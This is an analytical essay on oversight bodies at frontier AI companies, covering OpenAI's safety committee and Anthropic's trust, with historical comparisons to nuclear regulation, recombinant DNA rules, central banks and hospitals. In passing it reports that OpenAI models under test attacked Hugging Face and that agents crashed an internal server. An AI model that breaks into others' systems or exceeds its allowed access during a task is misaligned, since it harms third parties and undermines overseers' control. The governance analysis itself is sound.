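In 2025 OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure to make raising money easier. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected because they supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit. In October they allowed the plan on conditions that made an internal OpenAI arrangement a commitment to both states.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains these terms:

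- The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
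- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

The term about thresholds matters because OpenAI's staff and leadership write the thresholds. A committee that could act only when a model crossed one would depend on the people it was supposed to check, and it could do nothing about a danger that nobody had thought to include. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including badly designed chatbots that harm their users' mental health.

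OpenAI must warn California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court will hear disputes over the memorandum. Members of the public can't sue under it. The attorney general represents them, acting under Delaware law for the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

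Observers disagreed about how much this would achieve. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it's full of holes* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett saw a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

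Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said under oath that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He also said that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Weissman's objection, because it is evidence that the committee has used its power. But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or only that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

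### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee and became a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and is the best-known critic of the industry's safety practices to join the committee.

He also kept a post as senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work and does not limit his work on OpenAI's committee. Without it, he could have tested a competitor's model for the government while overseeing OpenAI. It also means the government loses an experienced evaluator for every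 company's models.

Christiano was an unlikely choice for a company seeking a reassuring name. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining. He wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

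His arrival also appears to meet one of the states' conditions, that a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Until he joined, all the other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so almost the same people ran the company and supervised it. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation also has money at stake, because it owns close to $200 billion of the company's shares.

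### What the committee finds out

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has published neither the contract containing the approval right nor the board resolution defining the committee's authority. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, but if its complaint about staffing is wrong, OpenAI could easily rebut it by naming the staff.

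It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the safety decisions OpenAI made before the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models' agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. These decisions were about a model still in development, and the committee's authority covers development as well as release. After the attack, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation. InternetUA reported in mid-September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

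A committee that thinks mainly about releases would have been too late, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, suggests a remedy. OpenAI now believes it should require structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The committee could then object during development, if OpenAI gives it the documents in time to read them.

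The committee depends on the people who test the models, and what happened to them in the summer is disputed. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and had designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

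Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects. Specialists may well do better work this way, but each may find a model acceptable in one subject while nobody considers what it could do with all its abilities together. Jain is the obvious person to consider this, so whether she has the time and authority to do it matters more than the dispute over the word "disbanded".

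OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, one of the three bodies to which Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter after OpenAI dismissed them. The California memorandum does not mention the council. It does refer to a Mission & Strategy Committee of the Foundation's board, whose members must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, but the similar names do not prove that the two bodies are connected. It is unclear who sits on the council, who appoints its members or whether it can do more than advise.

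### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give outsiders the power to elect some of the company's directors. The Trust holds this power through a special class of stock that pays nothing, and it does not vote on models. Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, including Christiano, who resigned before he joined the US government in 2024.

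The Trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. In May 2024 it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and it chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of a data company. According to TIME, which had seen the incorporation documents, its share was to rise to two in July and three in November because Anthropic had passed certain fundraising milestones. The board now has seven seats, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the Trust has the power to elect a majority, which would be four. It is harder to date when the Trust's choices first filled most of the seats.

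If the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can advise the executives. Anthropic has promised the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the business. If the executives go ahead anyway, the trustees can appeal to the board. If the board also refuses to act, the trustees' last resort is to replace the directors they elect and hope that the new ones act differently, but the model could be released before then.

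The directors the Trust elects are not its delegates. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that they owe duties to stockholders like any other directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which makes it harder for stockholders to sue if the board puts safety ahead of profit. But Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue if the board put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule that bars them from considering profit in safety decisions.

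| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a release | Staff test the model and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Staff test the model and report to executives |
| Approve it | The chief executive or a delegate | Executives, under the board |
| Carry it out | Company staff | Company staff |
| Halt it | The Safety and Security Committee, or the board | The board |
| Replace the directors | The Foundation's board | The Trust for its seats, stockholders for the rest |
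| Change these rules | The two boards, with notice to the attorneys general for some changes | A large enough majority of stockholders, for the rules on the Trust |

The Trust's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a supermajority of voting stockholders can rewrite the rules that govern it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. Amazon and Google, its largest investors in 2024, could not use it because their shares carried no votes, according to Israel.

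That protection depends on who holds the voting shares, which a stock market listing would change. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and in October it was widely expected to go public as soon as November, at a reported value above $2 trillion. Kahn writes that it has reportedly planned shares with extra votes for its founders, which critics say would leave ordinary stockholders little say. With enough votes, the founders could block outside investors who wanted to weaken the Trust, but with still more, they could rewrite the rules of the Trust that oversees them.

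In October, Christopher Stubbs became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. The other trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of the four is an AI safety researcher by profession, although Anthropic's founders had named AI safety as one of three kinds of expertise the Trust needed.

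One seat was still empty after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court, left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Taking the job was not improper, and Cuéllar may have been an entirely independent trustee. But a trustee who might later want a job from the executives has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would address this with few drawbacks.

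### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other frontier companies have no publicly known outside body with comparable power. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. DeepMind reviews its own models through committees of senior staff and has consulted outsiders on particular releases. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that more than thirty experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights advised DeepMind before it released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that their advice shaped the release, but they could not have stopped it.

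Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. Meta's Oversight Board rules on social media posts and has no authority over model releases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. In 2026 it merged with SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

An internal committee that answers to executives can still say no. Gadinis describes one at Microsoft that has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Difficult cases go to the chief executive, so the arrangement depends on the chief executive's continued support.

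### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use the strongest power any of these bodies has, the power to remove the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors, who owed stockholders no duty to make a profit. On 17 November four of them removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, the researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned.

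Few people doubted that OpenAI's directors had the right to remove Altman as chief executive. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, one of the directors, signed it too. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they held valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

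The directors could replace the chief executive but not the staff, and without the staff there would have been little of OpenAI left to govern. They also never publicly explained in detail why they had dismissed Altman. At the Musk trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been considering concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports video testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Employees might have been slower to sign if they had heard this in November 2023. But they might not have cared, since a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it.

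Gadinis says that the board, designed as a check on the chief executive, "dissolved on contact with him". That is a fair description of the attempt to dismiss Altman, but other checks wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. Employees lose little when a model is delayed for a few weeks, while removing a popular chief executive just before many of them can sell shares threatens their savings. Kolter's committee has delayed models without an employee revolt.

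The staff do not always side with management. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) describes a dispute, documented in internal Slack messages, in which the staff prevailed over Brockman, who had returned to the company with Altman. A committee that wanted to halt a release might now find allies among the people who defeated the board in 2023, if it told them its reasons.

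### Fried and Reiter's objection

In a paper on AI corporate governance, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examine "self-appointed mission guardians", people whom investors cannot remove and who decide how much profit to sacrifice for a cause. They argue that such guardians can overreach and harm both the investors and the mission, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic usually have the opposite worry, that commercial pressure will weaken the companies' safety bodies.

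They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in territories under Israeli control. Lawsuits followed, and pension funds in several American states sold their Unilever holdings. Fried and Reiter argue that the affair contributed to Unilever losing billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, so the sales continued against the board's wishes.

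Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The attempt to remove Altman endangered the company's finances and partnerships. Three of the four directors who had voted for it lost their seats as a result, and several prominent safety researchers later left. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less exposed because its stockholders have a "kill switch", meaning that a supermajority of them can override the Trust. They accept that this power may also make the Trust less effective at protecting safety.

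Guardians who use a power they can't sustain may lose it for good, as Fried and Reiter argue, but their argument is weaker as a case against guardians in general. Their two examples are open conflicts, and quiet successes seldom become public. By their own account, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements largely private for about twenty years. Outsiders learned of the delays that Kolter's committee requested only because Musk sued. It is also not certain that the researchers left because the board had acted. Jan Leike, one of the most senior, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is what the directors' supporters would have predicted if nobody had challenged Altman.

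The case for accepting investors' losses is also stronger when a product can hurt people who never bought shares. A halt that costs stockholders a billion dollars is worthwhile if it prevents a far more expensive disaster, but not if it protects only an ice cream maker's principles. Guardians can misjudge which case they are in, so they need good information and should have to explain their decisions. Fried and Reiter are right that neither company has done enough to hold its guardians to account.

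### Safety teams as independent agencies

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, drew a different lesson from 2023 in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). He points out that a board cannot check a chief executive if everything it knows comes from people the chief executive appoints. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who have no protection against dismissal. If the staff who test models find a danger, the group can disagree and recommend doing nothing.

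Caputo wanted AI companies to copy the American government's independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also has its own income, so it does not depend on Congress for its budget. In Caputo's version, safety teams would report directly to the board, which would have to ratify appointments to them. Team members could not lose their posts merely for unwelcome findings, and a separate fund would pay them even if the company stopped growing.

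He admits that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards useful products, and he still thinks that government regulation would be necessary. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would not automatically have saved the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because OpenAI accused them of misconduct, which counts as cause. But the rule would have obliged OpenAI to show its evidence to someone other than their managers, and that person could have told frightened colleagues whether the reasons were sound.

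American law has since moved away from Caputo's model. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and according to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a private company from protecting its own safety staff. But it removes the most familiar examples from Caputo's comparison, and it has made some companies more wary of a public regulator, because any president could direct one.

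Gadinis therefore favours an independent body that would write standards for AI companies, with outside auditors to check that the companies meet them. His precedent is accounting, where an industry club began writing international standards in 1973. A board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms replaced it in 2001, and regulators later gained a veto over who could serve. Caputo's protected employees would see more of a company from day to day than outside auditors would, but a chief executive would find the auditors much harder to dismiss. A company could adopt both, and each would help with the other's weakness.

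### Who ordered the pauses of autumn 2026

On 23 September, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Within a week, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) attributed the decision to the company and linked it to a wider industry push to let safety measures catch up.

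It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for this delay, approved it or was only told about it. Altman's speech a few days earlier suggests that the executives at least favoured it. The committee could have been involved without the public knowing, since its two earlier requests stayed private until Kolter testified.

Anthropic's pause looks even more like an executive's decision. On 30 November Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Trust may have encouraged it or known of it in advance, but has no power to order one. The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by Altman and Brockman themselves,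 which argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

These pauses are poor evidence that the oversight bodies are effective, because executives who choose to stop can also choose to start again. Stronger evidence would be a committee halting something the chief executive wanted to continue, but no such conflict has become public at either company since 2023. That may be because the bodies do their jobs well and executives act early to avoid conflict, or because the bodies ask for very little.

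### The White House commitment

On 29 September, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment on AI safety, which President Trump also signed. Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Zuckerberg attended. According to its text, the commitment is "morally binding". OpenAI appears to have called it the White House Accord when it later announced its embedded evaluators. James Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, describes the published excerpt in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

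The agreement encourages companies to set up internal controls over training, name a team to prevent their models from breaking into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said meant each company's own board of directors. No public authority would receive the reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not settle who would serve on it or what powers it would have.

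Görgen objects that the commitment leaves the companies to police themselves just after their models broke into other organisations' systems. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to create their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. A defender could answer that an outside audit is better than none. Reporting to directors in writing also improves on an informal chat with the head of safety, because directors who receive a bad report can't later claim ignorance.

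How much an auditor's report helps depends on who receives it. At OpenAI, it could go to a committee that can halt a release and whose chair does not sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, it would go to a board on which the Trust can choose some of the directors. At Meta, it would go to directors elected by the votes of the chief executive, Zuckerberg, who could replace anyone who sided with the auditor.

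## When experts take the decisions themselves

Even when a committee can halt a release, executives still decide what the company builds. A company can instead settle the tension between advisers and executives by giving both roles to the same people, so that those who understand a technology best also have authority over it. Parts of the AI industry already work like this. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, runs Anthropic. Governments have also given experts power over nuclear reactors and interest rates, among other things, and the results depended heavily on what the experts were deciding.

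### The technocracy movement

In 1919 William Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" for government by the people through their servants, the scientists and engineers. Howard Scott wanted engineers to have a larger role. He had worked on construction sites and claimed a European education, though he had no formal higher education. Late in 1919 he gathered a group in New York, mostly scientists and engineers, to measure how North America used its energy. The group broke up in 1921 with the survey unfinished. Scott tried again in 1932, during the Depression, with Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University.

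Scott believed that an economy based on prices could no longer distribute what machines could produce. He wanted engineers to run North America, from Panama to the North Pole, as one productive system without politicians or financiers. Everyone would receive an equal amount of energy certificates, which would replace money. Nobody could trade the certificates, and they would expire if unspent, so nobody could grow rich by saving. People would work four hours a day, four days a week, and retire at 45.

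The technocracy movement often explained its approach with a story about streetcars. Passengers insisted on riding on a dangerous outer platform despite laws and fines, so the engineer's solution was to build streetcars without platforms. This is a good solution because everybody agrees that passengers should not fall off. But people disagree about how long to work and whether everyone should have the same income, and engineers have no special way of answering those questions.

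Newspapers discovered technocracy in June 1932, and for some months it attracted more attention than any other plan for ending the Depression. The excitement soon ended. The American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of using questionable data, and in January 1933 Scott gave a national radio address that critics found confusing. His committee split the same month. One faction collapsed in 1936, while Scott's organisation survived and predicted that the price system would fail by 1937, and later that it would fail before 1940. Some historians think Roosevelt's New Deal made technocracy unnecessary. William Akin, a historian of the movement, blames its decline on the technocrats' failure to work out how they would come to power.

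Scott's engineers never governed, so nobody knows how well they would have done it. But they failed to convince most of the public, or their profession's main representative body, that technical skill entitled them to govern.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Unlike its scientific advisers, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission had the power to make decisions. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and required the Commission both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to license the reactors and make sure they were safe. Combining these jobs made some sense, because nearly everyone who understood reactors then worked for the Commission or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have struggled to find staff.

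The Commission wanted companies to build reactors, but strict safety rules made them more expensive. In 1961 it gave the regulatory staff their own director, who reported to the commissioners instead of to the manager in charge of development. The same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both regulation and development. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had missed the advisers' meeting on the hydrogen bomb, was their chairman from 1961 to 1971 and was enthusiastic about nuclear power.

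During the 1960s more and more critics complained that the Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. The Commission did not release some of the best evidence for their view until 1973. In 1965 scientists working for the Commission had found that an accident at one of the larger new reactors could be much worse than an official study had estimated in 1957.

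The Commission's own experts also gave its critics evidence. In tests on a small model of a reactor in Idaho, most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the Commission's laboratories testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling. The people who knew about these problems worked for an agency that did not want to slow down. In 1971 a federal appeals court had also ruled that the Commission's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law.

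Congress abolished the Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act, which the House passed in its final version by 372 votes to 1 and President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development of nuclear power and weapons until the Department of Energy absorbed it in 1977. Criticism of the Commission's double role was one reason for the change. The government also wanted one agency for all energy research after the oil crisis of 1973, and some supporters of nuclear power hoped a separate regulator would restore public confidence.

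Dividing the agency did not immediately change how its staff thought. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter's inquiry found traces of the old promotional attitude at the new regulator. More recently, critics have called the regulator too cautious. A body responsible only for safety takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for the electricity from a reactor it approves. In 2024 Congress told the regulator not to unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Separation therefore has a drawback, but the Atomic Energy Commission's record gives good reason to accept it, because the Commission's combined role discouraged it from acting on what its own experts had found. A company that sells an AI model and decides whether it is safe enough has the same two jobs, and its executives may also own shares in the company.

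### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Self-governance went better for biologists. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

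In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not punish anyone, but as far as anybody knows, everyone complied.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Most were biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Scientists could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Critics have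 since objected that the scientists defined the problem as one that only scientists could solve.

Berg's letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of American biological research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 and issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The committee then recommended how to apply them, for example which level of containment an unusual experiment needed. Legally it could only advise the NIH director, who made the decisions and usually agreed.

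The committee's recommendations were nevertheless close to decisive because scientists had to follow the guidelines to get NIH grants. From 1978, a university that took NIH money for this kind of research had to apply the guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it. One careless laboratory could therefore put its neighbours' grants at risk, so universities had a strong reason to enforce the guidelines through their own safety committees. When Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without his university's approval, the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

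Companies that took no money from the NIH did not have to follow its guidelines, and this sometimes gave them an advantage. In 1978 several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A team from Harvard had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down for the high level of containment the guidelines required for human DNA. Genentech, a new company in California, largely avoided the restrictions by using DNA that chemists had assembled from scratch, and announced its success that September.

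Most companies still chose to follow the guidelines. Genentech and Eli Lilly, for example, asked the committee for permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria at a time, which they needed to do to manufacture insulin. The NIH agreed to protect the trade secrets in such requests. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since Congress was considering bills to make the guidelines law, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already made them binding on everyone within its limits. Ignoring the committee would have strengthened the case for legislation. Cooperation also became easier as the committee relaxed the rules, and Congress never passed the bills.

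Voluntary compliance had limits. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency fined Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small company, for injecting genetically altered bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland without permission. Even the condition attached to grants worked poorly if nobody checked that researchers met it. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, an investigation of trials using the same kind of virus found 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had promptly reported only 39 to the NIH. By then the NIH had given up its power to approve individual gene therapy trials and left that to the FDA.

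No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. The guidelines may deserve some credit, but most biologists came to believe that the original danger had been small, so the committee's good record does not show how it would have handled a large one. The committee is still an example of how advice can gain force when a funder backs it. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a committee that wanted the same influence over them would need an ally the companies depend on, such as a government that buys their models.

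### Central banks

The independent central bank is the most popular example of successful expert power. A government that controls interest rates may cut them before an election to produce a short boom. Workers and firms learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Handing the decision to officials whom politicians cannot easily replace should make a promise to keep prices stable more believable.

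In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared the economic records of 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 with the independence of their central banks, which they scored mainly from the banks' legal charters. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation. Growth, unemployment and real interest rates had little connection with independence, so stable prices did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

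In the 1970s prices rose by about 5% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by 12.5% in Italy and 14.1% in Spain, which had some of the least independent. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review that is sceptical that independence lowers inflation. Alesina and Summers did not control for other influences on inflation, and they combined years of fixed exchange rates, when central banks had little freedom, with years of floating ones. The economist Jeffrey Fuhrer found that their measure of independence explained only about 8% of the variation in inflation, and that the relationship disappeared once he allowed for other economic conditions. But the economists Campillo and Miron used data from 1973 onwards and still found a large effect in 18 rich countries.

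The Congressional Research Service points out that in several studies, the kind of central bank independence most strongly linked to results came from rules that stop the bank from lending to the government. Rules about who appoints the bankers and how long they serve had little effect. If that is right, a clear ban on the most tempting misuse of an institution's power may do more good than protecting the experts who run it.

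Low inflation and an independent central bank may also have a common cause. Debelle and Fischer argue in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a nation that particularly dislikes inflation will tend both to keep it low and to create an independent bank. Germany, with its memory of hyperinflation, is the most likely example.

Later researchers have tried to isolate the effect of independence by following countries over time.

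- Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, built a model of what causes inflation and what leads countries to free their central banks. They did not find strong support for the idea that many years of independence necessarily lower inflation.
- Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that reform went with lower inflation mainly in countries whose politicians faced moderate constraints. Britain already had low inflation when it freed the Bank of England. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but its government could ignore the law, and hyperinflation followed.
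- Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Large reforms reduced the growth of money in excess of economic growth by about 2 to 3%, but this took around ten years. The benefit came mainly from reforms before 2001 and was not significant in autocracies.
- *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) examines 89 reforms and finds inflation about a quarter less variable five to nine years later. The countries that reformed had started with higher inflation, which might have settled down anyway, and the comparison only partly corrects for this.

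The European Central Bank published the paper by Jung and colleagues and has an obvious interest in its conclusion, but one of the three sceptics in the study by Baumann and colleagues worked for the Swiss central bank. The delay could explain some of the disagreement. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, also found a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. Independence probably helps where governments obey the law, though more slowly and less reliably than the comparison of 16 countries suggested.

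Experts who take the decisions themselves may also accept too much damage to everything else if they care mainly about the result they have to deliver. Debelle and Fischer calculated how much output countries lost while bringing inflation down. In the early 1980s the United States lost 1.8% of a year's output for each percentage point by which inflation fell, and Germany lost 3.6%, although people were supposed to trust the German central bank more. Recessions were generally deeper in countries with more independent central banks.

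For this reason Debelle and Fischer distinguish independence over goals from independence over instruments. A bank with goal independence can decide whether stable prices matter more than jobs. A bank with only instrument independence receives its goal from elected politicians and chooses how to reach it, as New Zealand's did under a contract with the government. Debelle and Fischer favour instrument independence alone, with a clear mandate and real accountability. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, add that publishing more information does not make a bank accountable unless someone can penalise it for missing its objectives. They also found substantial evidence that politicians still put pressure on legally independent banks, often successfully.

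### Doctors in charge of hospitals

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison between experts and professional managers. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) studied the 100 highest-rated American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care. The magazine U.S. News & World Report had scored the hospitals out of 100 on resources, death rates, patient safety, and reputation among doctors. Goodall looked up whether each chief executive had a medical degree.

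Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of those for digestive disorders and 37 of those for heart care. Their hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on average than those run by other managers, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Cancer hospitals run by doctors averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for the others. Doctors also ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's "Honor Roll", which lists hospitals that did well in at least six specialties. Hospital size did not explain the difference, and the pattern remained when Goodall left out a few famous hospitals that appeared on several lists.

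Goodall was careful not to claim that having doctors as chief executives made the hospitals better. All the data came from a single year, and the best hospitals may prefer to hire doctors, or be able to attract them. The ratings also partly measure reputation among doctors, who may think more highly of a hospital run by a respected colleague. In the cancer group, whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores.

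Broader comparisons have been less encouraging. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) began with 6,162 hospitals, about 30% of which had taken part in national surveys of patients' experiences and safety. Patients were more willing to recommend hospitals run by doctors, but after adjusting for other differences, the study found no significant link between a chief executive's background and any measure of quality. A 2024 study of academic hospitals, *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*, also found no significant difference in safety grades. One explanation it offers is that a hospital is too large and complicated for one person's expertise to matter much.

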